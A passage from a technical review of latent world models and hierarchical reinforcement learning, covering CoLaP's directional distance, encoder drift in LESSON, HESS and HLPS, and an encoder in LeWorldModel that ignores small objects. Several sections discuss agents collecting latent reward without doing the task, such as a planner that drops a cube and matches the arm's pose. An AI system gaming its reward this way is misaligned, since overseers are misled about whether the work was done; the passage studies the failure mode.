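*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) introduces a planner called CoLaP. The paper illustrates the problem with an agent that can walk straight to its goal across ice in 10 time steps or take a detour of 20. An agent that crosses the ice falls through half the time and stays stuck until the episode ends at step 50. The direct route therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, which is worse than the detour. A planner that relies on latent distance can still choose the ice, because an agent that has fallen in near the goal is still close to it.

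A symmetric time-to-goal barely helps. Falling in takes one step, so a symmetric distance also allows one step for climbing out. Since no route can be shorter than the shortest one,

d(fallen, goal) ≤ d(fallen, ice) + d(ice, goal) ≤ 1 + d(ice, goal)

The fall adds at most one step to the estimate, although the agent will never arrive.

CoLaP instead learns a distance that can differ by direction. Training increases the distance between randomly chosen frames, while keeping the distance from each frame to the next in the same recording at about one step or less. The recordings include falls into the hole, so the distance into it stays short, but none shows an agent climbing out, so the distance out grows. The planner learns which outcomes are irreversible without labelled failures, though it would also treat a real exit as impossible if no recording showed it.

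The planner also has to predict the fall. LeWorldModel predicts one average outcome, somewhere between crossing and falling, so CoLaP adds a network that samples eight possible futures for each plan and averages their times to the goal. CoLaP can also let a plan branch depending on what the agent will observe. The researchers used the simulator's record of the agent's position to find risky moments and trained the sampler on them more often. A robot with only a camera would need another way to find these moments.

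On four navigation and reaching tasks, Chowdhury and colleagues gave the planner the same eight futures without branching and changed only the cost function. The planner succeeded in 88.9% of trials with the directional time-to-goal, 61.1% with a symmetric version and 61.9% with latent distance. Across all nine tasks, the full system averaged 66.8% success, compared with 45.4% for LeWorldModel's standard planner.

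CoLaP did much worse on the three manipulation tasks. In one, the robot had to push a T-shaped block around a pit. The safe route first takes the pusher away from its position in the goal image, and CoLaP rarely planned far enough ahead to complete it. It succeeded in 13.5% of trials, while the standard planner pushed the block straight across the pit and succeeded in 37.5%.

In another task, a robot arm had to carry a cube past a hole in the table, and CoLaP succeeded in 0.5% of trials. The arm fills most of the image, and LeWorldModel's embedding barely changes when the cube moves. CoLaP computes time-to-goal from that embedding, so it has little information about where the cube is. The planner dropped the cube and matched the arm's pose in the goal image, much as the LEXA analysis would predict for a cosine reward. Policies trained on the same embeddings succeeded in 25% to 32.5% of trials,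 but they learned from recordings of the task and may have learned useful motions without locating the cube precisely.

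## Hierarchical agents: goal spaces that change during training

Hierarchical agents handle long tasks, such as the detour around CoLaP's pit, by dividing the work between two policies. An upper policy chooses a subgoal every c steps, and a lower policy controls the robot's joints to try to reach it. If c = 50 and an episode lasts 500 steps, the upper policy makes only ten decisions.

The subgoals are points in a learned latent space. The upper policy outputs a short vector g, often just two numbers, and earns the task's own reward, such as 1 for reaching the end of a maze. The lower policy earns a latent-distance reward at every step:

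r = −‖φ(s′) − g‖

Here s′ is the state after the action and φ is the encoder. In the main experiments below, the state is a list of positions and joint readings. Some versions replace the robot's coordinates with a coarse overhead image.

Designers of early systems chose the subgoal space by hand, such as the robot's x and y coordinates. A learned encoder saves them that work, but a robot at the start of a maze has no data from the far end, so the encoder must keep learning as the robot explores, even though both policies already depend on it.

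### What an encoder update changes

Suppose the end of the maze has the embedding (1, 0), and the agent stores this vector as a subgoal. An update then rotates the latent space by a quarter-turn, so the end of the maze now maps to (0, 1). If the robot goes there, its distance from the stored subgoal is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. A dead end that used to map to (0, −1) now maps to (1, 0), so a robot that walks into it matches the stored subgoal exactly.

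The new encoder is as good as the old one. If the agent re-embedded the end of the maze with it, the subgoal would become (0, 1) and the reward would be correct. The error comes from comparing a vector made before the update with one made after it. The swapped belief states that Everitt and colleagues analysed have the same fault.

These agents learn from a replay buffer of up to a million past steps, which also goes out of date when the encoder changes. A record of the robot arriving at the end of the maze may contain the subgoal (1, 0) and a reward of 0, although the reward for the same arrival would be −1.41 under the new encoder. The upper policy has also learned that the output (1, 0) leads to the end of the maze. That output now sends the robot to the dead end, so the upper policy has to relearn its choices even though the maze hasn't changed.

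### LESSON and HESS

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Subgoal Representations with Slow Dynamics*, introduced an agent called LESSON that trains its encoder at every step. The encoder minimizes

‖φ(sₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖² + max(0, m − ‖φ(sₜ) − φ(sₜ₊c)‖²)

The first term pulls the embeddings of successive states together. The second pushes apart the embeddings of states separated by c steps until their squared distance reaches a margin m, which prevents the encoder from mapping all states to the same point. A walking robot's joints swing quickly while its position changes slowly, so the encoder mostly keeps the position. In one task, the learned space closely resembled a map of the robot's x and y coordinates.

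In the main tests, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant had to walk through a U-shaped maze (Ant Maze), push a block out of its way (Ant Push), or push a block into a chasm and cross on top of it (Ant Fall). LESSON reached 100% success in Ant Maze after 1.5 million steps, more than twice as fast as an earlier method that also learned its subgoal space.

LESSON's loss depends only on distances between embeddings, so it doesn't penalize rotating the whole space, as the quarter-turn in the example does. LESSON expresses each subgoal as an offset from the robot's current embedding, so subgoals keep their meaning if the whole space shifts, but not if it rotates. It also computes the lower policy's reward when it collects each step, so its buffer mixes rewards computed with many versions of the encoder.

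*Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Latent Landmark Graphs* (2023) ran LESSON's original code on Ant Push. Performance rose early in training and then dropped, which the paper attributes to unstable subgoal representations. Drift could produce this pattern, but so could other instabilities in reinforcement learning.

LESSON's successor, HESS, limits the drift directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, kept the same kind of loss and added a stability term:

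average of λ(s) · ‖φ(s) − φ_old(s)‖

Here φ_old is the encoder just before the update. The weight λ(s) is 0.1 for the 30% of stored states that already fit the main loss best, and 0 for the rest. Moving a well-fitted state's embedding from (1, 0) to (0, 1) adds 0.1 × 1.41 ≈ 0.14 to its loss. A pure rotation doesn't improve the main loss, so even this small penalty discourages it. Embeddings of newly discovered places can still move freely. Small movements can add up over many updates, because each penalty measures movement only from the previous encoder.

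Plots of embeddings from the image version of Ant Maze show that, with the stability term, embeddings near the start of the maze hardly moved after 250,000 steps of training. Without the term, all the embeddings kept changing substantially. To send the robot in the correct direction, the upper policy then had to choose a subgoal above the starting point in latent space at 250,000 steps, but one to the right of it at 650,000 steps. This change is close to the quarter-turn in the example.

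HESS was tested on harder versions of the tasks, in which the robot starts far from the goal and gets a reward only when it arrives. It clearly outperformed five other methods, including LESSON, on every task. But HESS also has a new exploration strategy, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of drift. Removing only the stability term hurt performance more with images than with lists of positions.

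Drift also affects exploration. HESS divides the latent space into cells, counts visits to each, and favours subgoals in rarely visited cells. If an update to the representation moves a familiar corridor into an unvisited cell, the corridor counts as new. HESS therefore also bases its choice on how close the robot has come to subgoals in each direction. Success rates were much lower without this second measure.

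### HLPS

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning*, took a different approach with HLPS. Their encoder treats the network's output for each state as a noisy measurement of the true subgoal vector, and uses a Gaussian process to smooth these measurements across similar states. Two states a distance D apart have the correlation

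(1 + √3·D/ℓ) · exp(−√3·D/ℓ)

The agent learns the length ℓ. The correlation is 0.48 at a distance of ℓ and 0.03 at 3ℓ, so nearby states influence each other much more than distant ones. The smoothed vectors are

Z = C(C + σ²I)⁻¹F

where each row of F is the network's output for one state, C contains the covariances between states, and σ² is the noise variance. For example, take two nearly identical states, with both the variance of the subgoal vectors and σ² equal to 1. If the network's output for one state jumps by 1, that state's smoothed vector moves by only 1/3. If both outputs jump by 1, it moves by 2/3.

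Smoothing therefore dampens isolated jumps, but the formula alone doesn't prevent the quarter-turn, because if every row of F rotates together, Z rotates by the same amount. The evidence for HLPS's stability comes from its experiments. In plots from Ant Fall, the HLPS latent space didn't change significantly after 5 million steps, while those of HESS and LESSON kept shifting and often produced subgoals that the robot couldn't reach.

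Wang and colleagues added random noise to Ant's position and trained each agent ten times. They also tested a seven-jointed arm that had to push a cylinder to a target. With rewards only for success, the final success rates were:

| Task | HLPS | HESS | LESSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Maze | 93% | 84% | 77% |
| Ant Maze, images | 79% | 67% | 71% |
| Ant Push | 91% | 77% | 71% |
| Ant Push, images | 87% | 73% | 67% |
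| Ant Fall | 79% | 29% | 54% |
| Ant Fall, images | 74% | 30% | 32% |
| Pushing a cylinder | 54% | 21% | 1% |

Despite its stability term, HESS did worse than LESSON on Ant Fall. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its visit counts, which combine visits from different versions of the latent space and can mislead exploration, especially when the goal varies between episodes. HLPS also did best without the added noise, so its advantage doesn't come only from coping with noise. HLPS did only slightly worse when given a loss similar to LESSON's, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the Gaussian process.

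### Freezing or slowing the encoder

Freezing the encoder stops drift completely, but the encoder then can't learn about places the robot hasn't reached. Li and colleagues tested this with LESSON on the image version of Ant Push by stopping the encoder's training after 200,000, 350,000, 500,000 or 1 million steps, and found that stopping early hurt performance.

Freezing a goal representation is easier when the training data already exist. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) describes HIQL, a hierarchical agent that learns its goal representation as part of a value function, then freezes it before training both policies. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared frozen and changing encoders in a language model trained with an extra reward computed from embeddings. Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of this extra reward was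 0.002 with the frozen encoder and 0.087 with the changing one. The model's win rates on a standard benchmark were 90.8% and 87.1%, respectively. The language model's encoder had already learned from large amounts of text, so freezing it did less harm than freezing the encoder of a robot that has seen only half of a maze.

As a compromise, HESS updates the encoder less often, every 100 episodes. Updating it every 50 episodes slightly reduced performance, and when it was updated every 500, the agent rarely learned to solve the image version of Ant Maze.

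An agent can also use a slowly changing copy of the encoder. *Imagine Beyond!* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2025) did this with DRAG, a successor to RIG that has a single policy. After each encoder update, the copy moves a fraction τ of the way towards the new weights. If the encoder changes once and then stays fixed, the copy covers half the gap in about 14 updates with τ = 0.05 and about 69 with τ = 0.01. Setting τ to 0.05 worked well, 0.01 was too slow, and using the latest encoder directly was less stable.

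The experiments comparing RIG and DRAG also show that more drift doesn't always mean worse learning. Drift here is how far the embeddings of a fixed set of maze images moved between checkpoints. RIG's embeddings almost stopped moving, but only because the agent was stuck near the first U-turn and had nothing new to learn from. DRAG, which trains its autoencoder more heavily on poorly represented images, had more drift than RIG but learned to reach about 80% of test positions across the environments. RIG stayed below 60% even with the best of four added strategies for choosing goals. Both agents used the same kind of slowly updated copy of the encoder, so the policy could adapt gradually while the encoder kept learning.

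*RAIL* (2026), a method for learning from demonstrations, lets embeddings move as long as the policy's behaviour stays similar. It saves a copy of the encoder before each round of updates, runs the policy on embeddings from both versions, and penalizes differences between the outputs. This penalty is less restrictive than HESS's stability term, which penalizes movement whether or not it affects the policy. But it protects only the policy's current behaviour, not the stored rewards or subgoals.

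### Re-encoding goals and recomputing rewards

If the agent stores goal images instead of goal embeddings, it can embed the images again after every encoder update. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) uses a similar method for an agent that learns a series of tasks. After each task, the method updates the encoder and recomputes the embeddings of all the agent's stored behaviours.

The computation needed to re-embed stored data depends on how much the agent stores and how often the encoder changes. One of the exploration methods in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) re-embeds a memory of 2,048 items after every update, while another keeps a queue of the same size without re-embedding it. Re-embedding a million-step buffer after each of LESSON's updates would take far more computation.

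The upper policy in a hierarchical agent can output any vector, including one that doesn't correspond to any state the robot has seen. Unlike a goal given as a photograph, such a subgoal may have no image to re-encode. HESS sometimes starts from the embedding of a visited state, but then moves the subgoal further out to encourage exploration.

Recomputing old rewards helps only if the agent updates the goals as well. If it embeds the end of the maze with the new encoder but keeps the old subgoal (1, 0), recomputing changes the correct stored reward of 0 to −1.41. GoalLadder avoids this by updating its goal and its stored rewards together. The value function still needs further training because it learned from the old rewards.

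HESS reduces the need for recalculation by giving the lower policy the embedding as an input along with the original state. The reward is then always the negative distance between two of the policy's inputs, whichever encoder produced them. But the policy still has to learn how its actions change the new embeddings.

### When the lower policy changes

Stored subgoals can become misleading even with a fixed encoder. An untrained lower policy may fall over on its way to a subgoal that it later reaches easily, so old records underestimate how useful that subgoal is. Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Diffusional Subgoals*, describe a common remedy from an earlier agent, HIRO, which replaces the subgoal in an old record with one that would make the current lower policy take roughly the recorded actions. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping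 for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) points out that the upper policy then no longer learns directly from that record about the subgoal it originally chose.

Both papers address changes in the lower policy, which would continue even if the encoder stopped drifting. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical methods, suggests learning the components separately so that each has a stable target. Training the encoder separately requires collecting suitable data before the policies start to learn, which is difficult in an unexplored maze.

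*Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a second learned space. Its method builds a graph of visited states and trains another encoder to reflect which states are connected. The lower policy gets an extra reward when this encoder indicates that the robot's state is well connected to the subgoal. This reward can correct for walls that straight-line distance ignores. But the second encoder also keeps training as the graph changes, so the extra reward can drift too.

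### Does the agent exploit drift?

The experiments show that drift can slow learning and make it less stable, but they don't show agents exploiting it. The LESSON, HESS and HLPS papers measure success by the real position of the robot or object. None of them plots the lower policy's latent reward against the robot's real distance from the place a subgoal originally represented, which would reveal exploitation.

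It is hard to isolate how much drift hurts performance. Wang and colleagues also tested a hierarchical agent whose subgoals were the robot's true x and y coordinates, which can't drift. Without added noise, this agent succeeded in 64% of trials in Ant Maze and 28% in Ant Fall, compared with 89% and 54% for LESSON. Other parts of LESSON's design therefore more than made up for any performance it lost to drift.

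These agents would also have difficulty exploiting drift. A false match, such as the dead end in the example, may disappear at the next update, before the lower policy has learned to reach it. If the match lasts longer, the upper policy still gets no reward when the robot walks into the dead end, so training tends to push it toward different subgoals. An agent trained only to match a goal embedding has no second reward to correct it.

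An agent could exploit the encoder more deliberately by choosing its experiences so that the encoder learns to place easy states near the subgoals. *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prevents a more direct way of getting the same result by not letting the policies' losses change the goal encoder. Its agent learns from a fixed dataset, so it can't influence the encoder through new experiences either. LESSON, HESS and HLPS train their encoders on data that their own policies collect, so their agents could influence the encoder this way, but none of their experiments tests whether an agent learns to do so.

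## LeWorldModel on small-object scenes: an encoder that drops the objects

World models need a safeguard against collapse, as LESSON did. Their encoder and predictor often learn together by minimizing the prediction loss

‖P(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

where P is the predictor and aₜ is the action. If the encoder outputs the same vector c for every image and the predictor always outputs c, this loss is zero.

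*iQRL* (Scannell, Kujanpää et al., 2024) calls this complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, the embeddings vary but span fewer dimensions than the latent space has. This can be harmless. If a task depends only on a block's position on a table, embeddings with 192 coordinates can vary in just two directions and still record that position. In the paper's experiments, dimensional collapse only stopped agents from learning in some of the more complex tasks. Embeddings can also vary in all 192 directions but contain nothing about the block. This is partial collapse, which can't be detected by counting dimensions.

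### A goal that every image matches

In complete collapse, the goal photograph also gets the embedding c, so the distance to the goal is zero for every image and every goal. The reward −‖z − g‖ is always at its maximum of 0. A reward that equals 1 whenever ‖z − g‖ < ε would indicate success at the first step, before the robot has moved. Predictions and success rates would look perfect in the training logs, and the failure could be detected only by measuring the real block.

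A planner does badly in a more obvious way, because every plan gets the same score. In *No Gaussian Required*, Boylan and Hokamp (2026) produced this failure deliberately by removing the safeguard against collapse from LeWorldModel, the world model that CoLaP builds on. In a two-room navigation task, the prediction loss fell to about zero, but the planner reached 28% of its goals, compared with 85.5% with the safeguard.

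### Stopping the gradient

The encoder produces both the embedding given to the predictor and the target that the prediction has to match. With a linear predictor, halving every embedding halves both the prediction and the target, which cuts the squared error to a quarter, so ordinary training can shrink the embeddings towards zero. One safeguard is a stop-gradient, which holds the target constant when the encoder's update is computed. The update then accounts for how the encoder affects the prediction, but not for how it could make the target easier to predict.

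Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this prevents collapse in a simple setting. The world has a finite number of states, and a table Φ holds one embedding per row. If x is a list with a 1 in the current state's place and zeros elsewhere, the embedding is z = Φᵀx. The predictor is a matrix P, and e = Pᵀz − Φᵀy is its error when the next state is y. Training with a stop-gradient changes Φ at the rate

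dΦ/dt = −2·E[x eᵀ]·Pᵀ

The proof also assumes that P is always the best linear predictor for the current embeddings. The errors of such a predictor are uncorrelated with its input, so E[z eᵀ] = 0. Multiplying the equation by Φᵀ then gives

Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) = −2·E[z eᵀ]·Pᵀ = 0

ΦᵀΦ therefore never changes. This matrix determines the length of each column of Φ and the angles between columns, so no coordinate of the embedding can shrink to zero, and two coordinates that start out different cannot become identical.

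The stop-gradient and an optimal predictor both matter. When Tang and colleagues trained two-coordinate embeddings in 100 randomly generated worlds, the coordinates started to align if they removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor. In practice, the predictor can only approximate the optimum, for example by learning faster than the encoder.

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to predictors that take actions as input, encoders that read several recent observations, and targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The theorem still requires a linear encoder and predictor, infinitely small training steps, and a predictor that is optimal throughout training. In tests with neural networks on simulated robots, embeddings that started with 50 independent directions lost most of them without a stop-gradient and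 fewer with one. On 20 grid-world tasks, only the slowly updated copy preserved the number of independent directions, although the theorem also covers an ordinary stop-gradient.

These theorems guarantee that the embeddings keep varying, but not that they vary with the block's position. Tang and colleagues show that when transitions between states are equally likely in both directions, training favours features that are easy to predict from one step to the next. The colour of a wall is easy to predict, whether or not it matters to the task.

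### LeWorldModel and SIGReg

The other common safeguard is a regularizer, an extra term in the loss that penalizes embeddings for being too similar. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use one without any stop-gradient. Their encoder, with about 5 million parameters, turns a 224 by 224 image into 192 numbers. A predictor with about 10 million parameters takes up to three recent embeddings and the actions, and predicts the next embedding. Both learn together from recordings, without rewards, by minimizing

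‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ·SIGReg(Z)

Here ẑₜ₊₁ is the prediction, Z is a batch of embeddings, and λ = 0.1. SIGReg measures how far the batch is from a standard bell curve in all 192 dimensions. It draws 1,024 random directions and projects the embeddings onto each one, which gives a list of numbers h₁, …, h_N per direction. It then computes

T = ∫ w(t) · |(1/N) Σₙ exp(i·t·hₙ) − exp(−t²/2)|² dt

The first term inside the bars describes the distribution of the projected numbers, the second describes a standard bell curve in the same way, and w(t) is a weighting function. If every embedding is zero, the first term equals 1 for all t, while the second falls to 0.14 at t = 2, so the penalty is large. SIGReg is the average of T over the directions. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, embeddings that follow a standard bell curve in every direction also follow one jointly. A perfect score therefore rules out both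 complete and dimensional collapse.

LeWorldModel plans with the cross-entropy method, minimizing the squared distance ‖ẑ_H − g‖² between the last predicted embedding and the goal embedding. In Push-T, a small neural network could predict the block's location from the embedding with a correlation of 0.999.

But SIGReg doesn't require the embeddings to contain the block's location. *AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that regularizers of this kind depend only on the overall distribution of embeddings, not on the actions that led from one to the next. If the images are varied enough, an encoder can satisfy the regularizer with embeddings that contain no information about the effects of actions.

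*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that an encoder can discard crucial information and still minimize both terms of the loss. Suppose a world has two variables, s, which settles down by itself and follows a bell curve in the data, and u, which grows at every step unless the agent corrects it. If the next value of s depends only on s and the action, an encoder that outputs a rescaled s and ignores u allows perfect predictions, and its embeddings follow a perfect bell curve. Both terms are then at their minimum, even though the embedding contains no information about u, the variable the agent needs to control.

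### From 98% to 3 in 1,200

*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of this sort, which the researchers encountered while preparing to test planners that take their goals as sentences. JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) models, including LeWorldModel, predict embeddings instead of pixels. The researchers needed scenes in which a sentence could specify which of several objects was meant, so they built a simulated benchmark called SLIM.

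A SLIM scene shows a flat arena from above, with a round pusher, up to three small objects and two coloured zones. On the easy level, the pusher only has to reach a zone. On the medium level, it has to push an object into a zone straight ahead. On the hard level, the pusher, object and zone are slightly out of line, so the pusher has to steer the object. The very hard level requires a long diagonal push. The planner receives an image of the finished scene as its goal, and the simulator determines success from the real positions.

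Strohm and colleagues trained LeWorldModel on 10,000 recorded episodes of a pusher nudging and shoving objects. Across three training runs, it succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials on SLIM, while the same architecture trained on Push-T succeeded in 98% of trials on that task. The SLIM scenes were solvable, since a hand-written controller with access to the true positions completed every trial on the first three levels and 28% on the fourth. Even moving in one fixed direction without looking at the goal solved 8% of the scenes when the researchers picked the best direction and duration for each level afterwards.

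### Finding the fault

The researchers first checked whether the embeddings contained the positions of the pusher and the objects by training a small neural network to predict them. In an arena 512 pixels wide, the network's average error was 163 pixels for the pusher and 168 for the objects. Always guessing the average position gives an error of about 165 pixels, so the network had learned essentially nothing. Because the positions were missing rather than just badly scaled, a different distance function on the same embeddings would be unlikely to help.

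Next, they fed 32 random actions into the predictor from the same starting embedding and divided the variance of the predictions across actions by the average squared movement of the predicted embedding. This ratio was 0.00038 on SLIM and 0.67 on Push-T, so on SLIM the model predicted nearly the same future whatever the pusher did. Its error on SLIM over ten steps was 12.4 times the true movement per step, about what it would get by predicting no change.

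As a result, the planning cost barely varied between action sequences. Over 1,000 random sequences, its standard deviation was 0.1% of its mean. Across 64 sequences in each of 30 easy scenes, the planner's ranking had a correlation of −0.02 with the actual results in the simulator, so it was no better than chance.

The embeddings had not collapsed completely, because SIGReg kept them spread out. With SIGReg's weight set to either a third or three times the usual value, the model still succeeded in at most 1 of 400 trials. The probes don't show what the embeddings contained instead of the positions. They may have recorded the coloured zones, which differ between scenes but never move during an episode. An encoder that recorded only the zones would produce varied embeddings that are trivial to predict.

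### How much of the image responds to actions

Strohm and colleagues suspected that the encoder dropped the pusher and objects because they changed little of the image. Under the same random actions, 0.64% of the image changed per prediction step in Push-T and 0.37% in SLIM. Most of the gap came from the objects. Over 25 steps, the T-shaped block in Push-T typically moved 27 pixels, while a SLIM object moved about 1 pixel because the small pusher rarely hit it.

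To test this explanation, they changed the physics of SLIM, collected new recordings for each version, and trained LeWorldModel again:

| Version of SLIM | Share of image changing per step | Sensitivity to actions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.35% | 0.0008 | 0.5% |
| Objects twice as wide | 0.36% | 0.0003 | 0% |
| Lighter objects, larger and faster pusher | 1.10% | 0.88 | 10% |
| Larger pusher still | 1.65% | 0.88 | 53% |

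The shares here use the benchmark's own distribution of random actions, so the original scene's share is 0.35% instead of 0.37%. Doubling the objects' width made no difference, because the pusher still rarely hit them. When actions changed more of the image, the encoder kept the information about the objects and the planner began to work.

The evidence is limited because each row comes from a single training run. A larger pusher also makes the task slightly easier. Random actions succeeded in about 4% of trials in the last two versions and in none in the original. Because the pusher and the objects both changed more of the image, the experiment can't show which mattered. The third row shows that sensitivity to actions isn't enough for good planning. Among 28 trained models, every one with a sensitivity below about 0.05 failed, but success rates above that level ranged from 1% to 83%.

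A model trained on scenes with one object failed in the same way, so distracting objects weren't the cause either. A model with an encoder about four times as large also failed this way.

### Recovering the action

The repair was to add an inverse-dynamics loss. A small extra network h looks at two successive embeddings and tries to work out which action came between them:

‖h(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖²

If the embeddings omit the pusher, h can't recover which way it moved and can do little better than predict the average action. The error backpropagates into the encoder, which can reduce it by encoding the pusher. Strohm and colleagues also applied h to the predicted embeddings, so that the predictor would also reflect the action. They discarded h after training, so the planner used the same components as before.

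Success on SLIM rose from 0.3% to 34.8%, averaged over three training runs. The probe's error fell to 8.5 pixels for the pusher and 15 for the objects, and the correlation between the planner's ranking and the real results rose to 0.84 on the easy level. Most of the improvement was in moving the pusher. The repaired model succeeded in 99% of easy trials, 24% of medium ones, 16% of hard ones and none of the very hard ones. The medium result is weak evidence of deliberate pushing, because the best fixed direction solved 20% of those scenes. No fixed direction solved any of the hard scenes.

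Several controls show where the improvement came from:

| Training | Success on SLIM |
|---|---|
| Original LeWorldModel | 0.3% |
| Inverse-dynamics loss with shuffled actions | 0.2% |
| Loss on predicted embeddings only | 1.0% |
| Loss on the encoder only | 29.8% |
| Both losses | 34.8% |
| Frozen DINOv2 encoder | 4.8% |
| Frozen DINOv2 encoder with both losses | 16.3% |

In the shuffled version, h had to match each pair of embeddings to an action from elsewhere in the batch. The network and the amount of computation were the same, but the targets carried no useful information, and the improvement disappeared. Most of the improvement came from applying the loss to the encoder. Frozen DINOv2, the general-purpose encoder used in DINO-WM, did better than the original but worse than an encoder that could learn from the actions. With DINOv2 frozen, the inverse-dynamics loss could train only a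 thin layer on top of it. The DINOv2 and predicted-embedding rows each come from one training run, and the others are averages of three.

The repair didn't carry over to the larger encoder. Its sensitivity to actions recovered, but it located objects only to within 72 pixels and succeeded in 3.3% of trials. All versions had the same number of training epochs, so the larger encoder may have needed more training.

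### What an inverse-dynamics loss preserves

Working out an action requires information about the pusher, but not necessarily about the objects. Strohm and colleagues describe the recovery of the objects' positions as an empirical finding, not something the loss guarantees. The weight given to the loss also mattered. At a tenth of the usual weight, the model succeeded in 41% of easy trials but only 1% of hard ones, so the ability to move the pusher returned at a much lower weight than the ability to push objects.

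Toso and colleagues give a guarantee for linear worlds. Their version of h must recover all H actions in a sequence from only the first and last embeddings. If it does so perfectly, and the recorded actions are varied enough, the encoder can't have discarded any direction in which actions can move the state within H steps. A longer sequence can therefore keep the encoder from discarding things that an action affects only after a delay. Perfect recovery requires the embedding to have at least as many coordinates as there are numbers in the H actions, so in practice the researchers don't expect the loss to reach zero and use it only to encourage the encoder to keep this information.

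Boylan and Hokamp replaced SIGReg with an inverse-dynamics loss that requires h to pick the true action out of the N actions in the batch. A collapsed encoder gives h the same input every time, so h can't beat chance, and its average loss is at least ln N, or about 4.6 for 100 actions. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) uses the squared error instead. With that loss, a collapsed encoder adds only the variance of the actions to the total loss, which may be too little to outweigh the benefit of easy predictions. When Boylan and Hokamp tested both losses on a task with a two-jointed arm, two of three training runs collapsed with the squared error, and none collapsed when h had to pick out the true action.

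In a scene with a drawer, a window, buttons and a cube, their method succeeded in 80% of trials and SIGReg in 58%. Random actions scored 52% in a single test of 50 trials, because many episodes began close to the goal. On Push-T, their method did worse than SIGReg, 86.7% to 93.2%. They attribute this to the loss giving too little weight to parts of the scene that the agent controls only weakly, such as the block.

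If the recorded robot always moved towards the centre of the table, h could guess the action from the robot's position alone, without using any change between the two embeddings. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) tries to prevent this by giving h only the difference between the embeddings.

Qiao and colleagues use an inverse-dynamics loss for another purpose, to help make a model robust to image noise. They train the encoder and predictor to make the same prediction from a clean image and a noisy copy. A model could achieve this by discarding whatever the noise disturbs, so they keep the inverse-dynamics loss active to penalize that solution. On Push-T with strong image noise, success rose from 15.3% to 81.5%.

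### A flat cost or a false success?

If the embedding contains neither the pusher nor the objects, all plans score equally well and the planner has no basis for choosing among them. If the embedding keeps the pusher but loses the objects, the cost measures only whether the pusher is in the right place. An agent trained on that reward could collect all of it by moving the pusher to its goal position and leaving the object where it was.

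The SLIM experiment shows the first kind of damage. The cost was flat, it ranked plans randomly, and the planner failed. Strohm and colleagues didn't train a policy on the latent distance, so they couldn't observe one earning reward without doing the task. They also don't report how far apart the original model's start and goal embeddings were. Since the two images differ mainly in the positions of the pusher and an object, an encoder that ignores both should give them similar embeddings. An agent might then receive a thresholded reward for success at the first step, as in complete collapse, but this is an inference from the probes.

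The two-variable world in Toso and colleagues' paper comes closer to a false success, at least in theory. Suppose s halves at every step, u grows by 20%, and the goal is to bring both to zero. After 20 steps without any action, s is a millionth of its starting value and u is 38 times as large. With an encoder that ignores u, the goal appears to have been reached.

Their experiment with a pole balanced on a cart is less clear. A simple feedback controller derived from a model trained with SIGReg failed in all ten trials, while one derived from a model trained with the inverse-dynamics loss succeeded in all ten. But planners that searched through action sequences using the same SIGReg models succeeded in at least nine of ten trials. Those models must therefore have kept enough information about the pole, and the controller probably failed because the models' predictions were inaccurate near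 the balance point.

The closest observed example of a false success with LeWorldModel is CoLaP's cube task, where the planner dropped the cube and matched the arm's pose to the goal. The embedding still changed with the arm's pose, so it gave the planner a clear direction to follow, but that direction led away from the task.

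## TwoRoom navigation: latent distance that falls as the agent moves away

The TwoRoom task shows an overhead view of a dot that moves between two rooms through a single doorway. Only the dot's position changes. LeWorldModel records that position accurately in its embedding, but its planner usually fails when the goal is far away.

In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt LeWorldModel from its published code and paper and tested it on goal images taken from later in the same recording. The planner succeeded in 94% of trials when the goal was 25 steps ahead and it had 50 steps to get there, but in 26% when the goal was 100 steps ahead and it had 150. The original released LeWorldModel weights scored 84% and 14%.

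Prediction error seems an unlikely cause of the planner's failure. The predictor's errors grow as it forecasts further ahead, but its forecasts were still good at 25 steps, which is as far ahead as the planner plans. In a follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh compared the forecasts with a baseline that assumes nothing moves. The predictor's error was 9% of the baseline's after 25 steps and 19% after 75.

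### Where latent distance stops growing

Singh then encoded images of the dot at many recorded positions and compared latent distance with true distance for 7,140 pairs:

| True distance (arena units) | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

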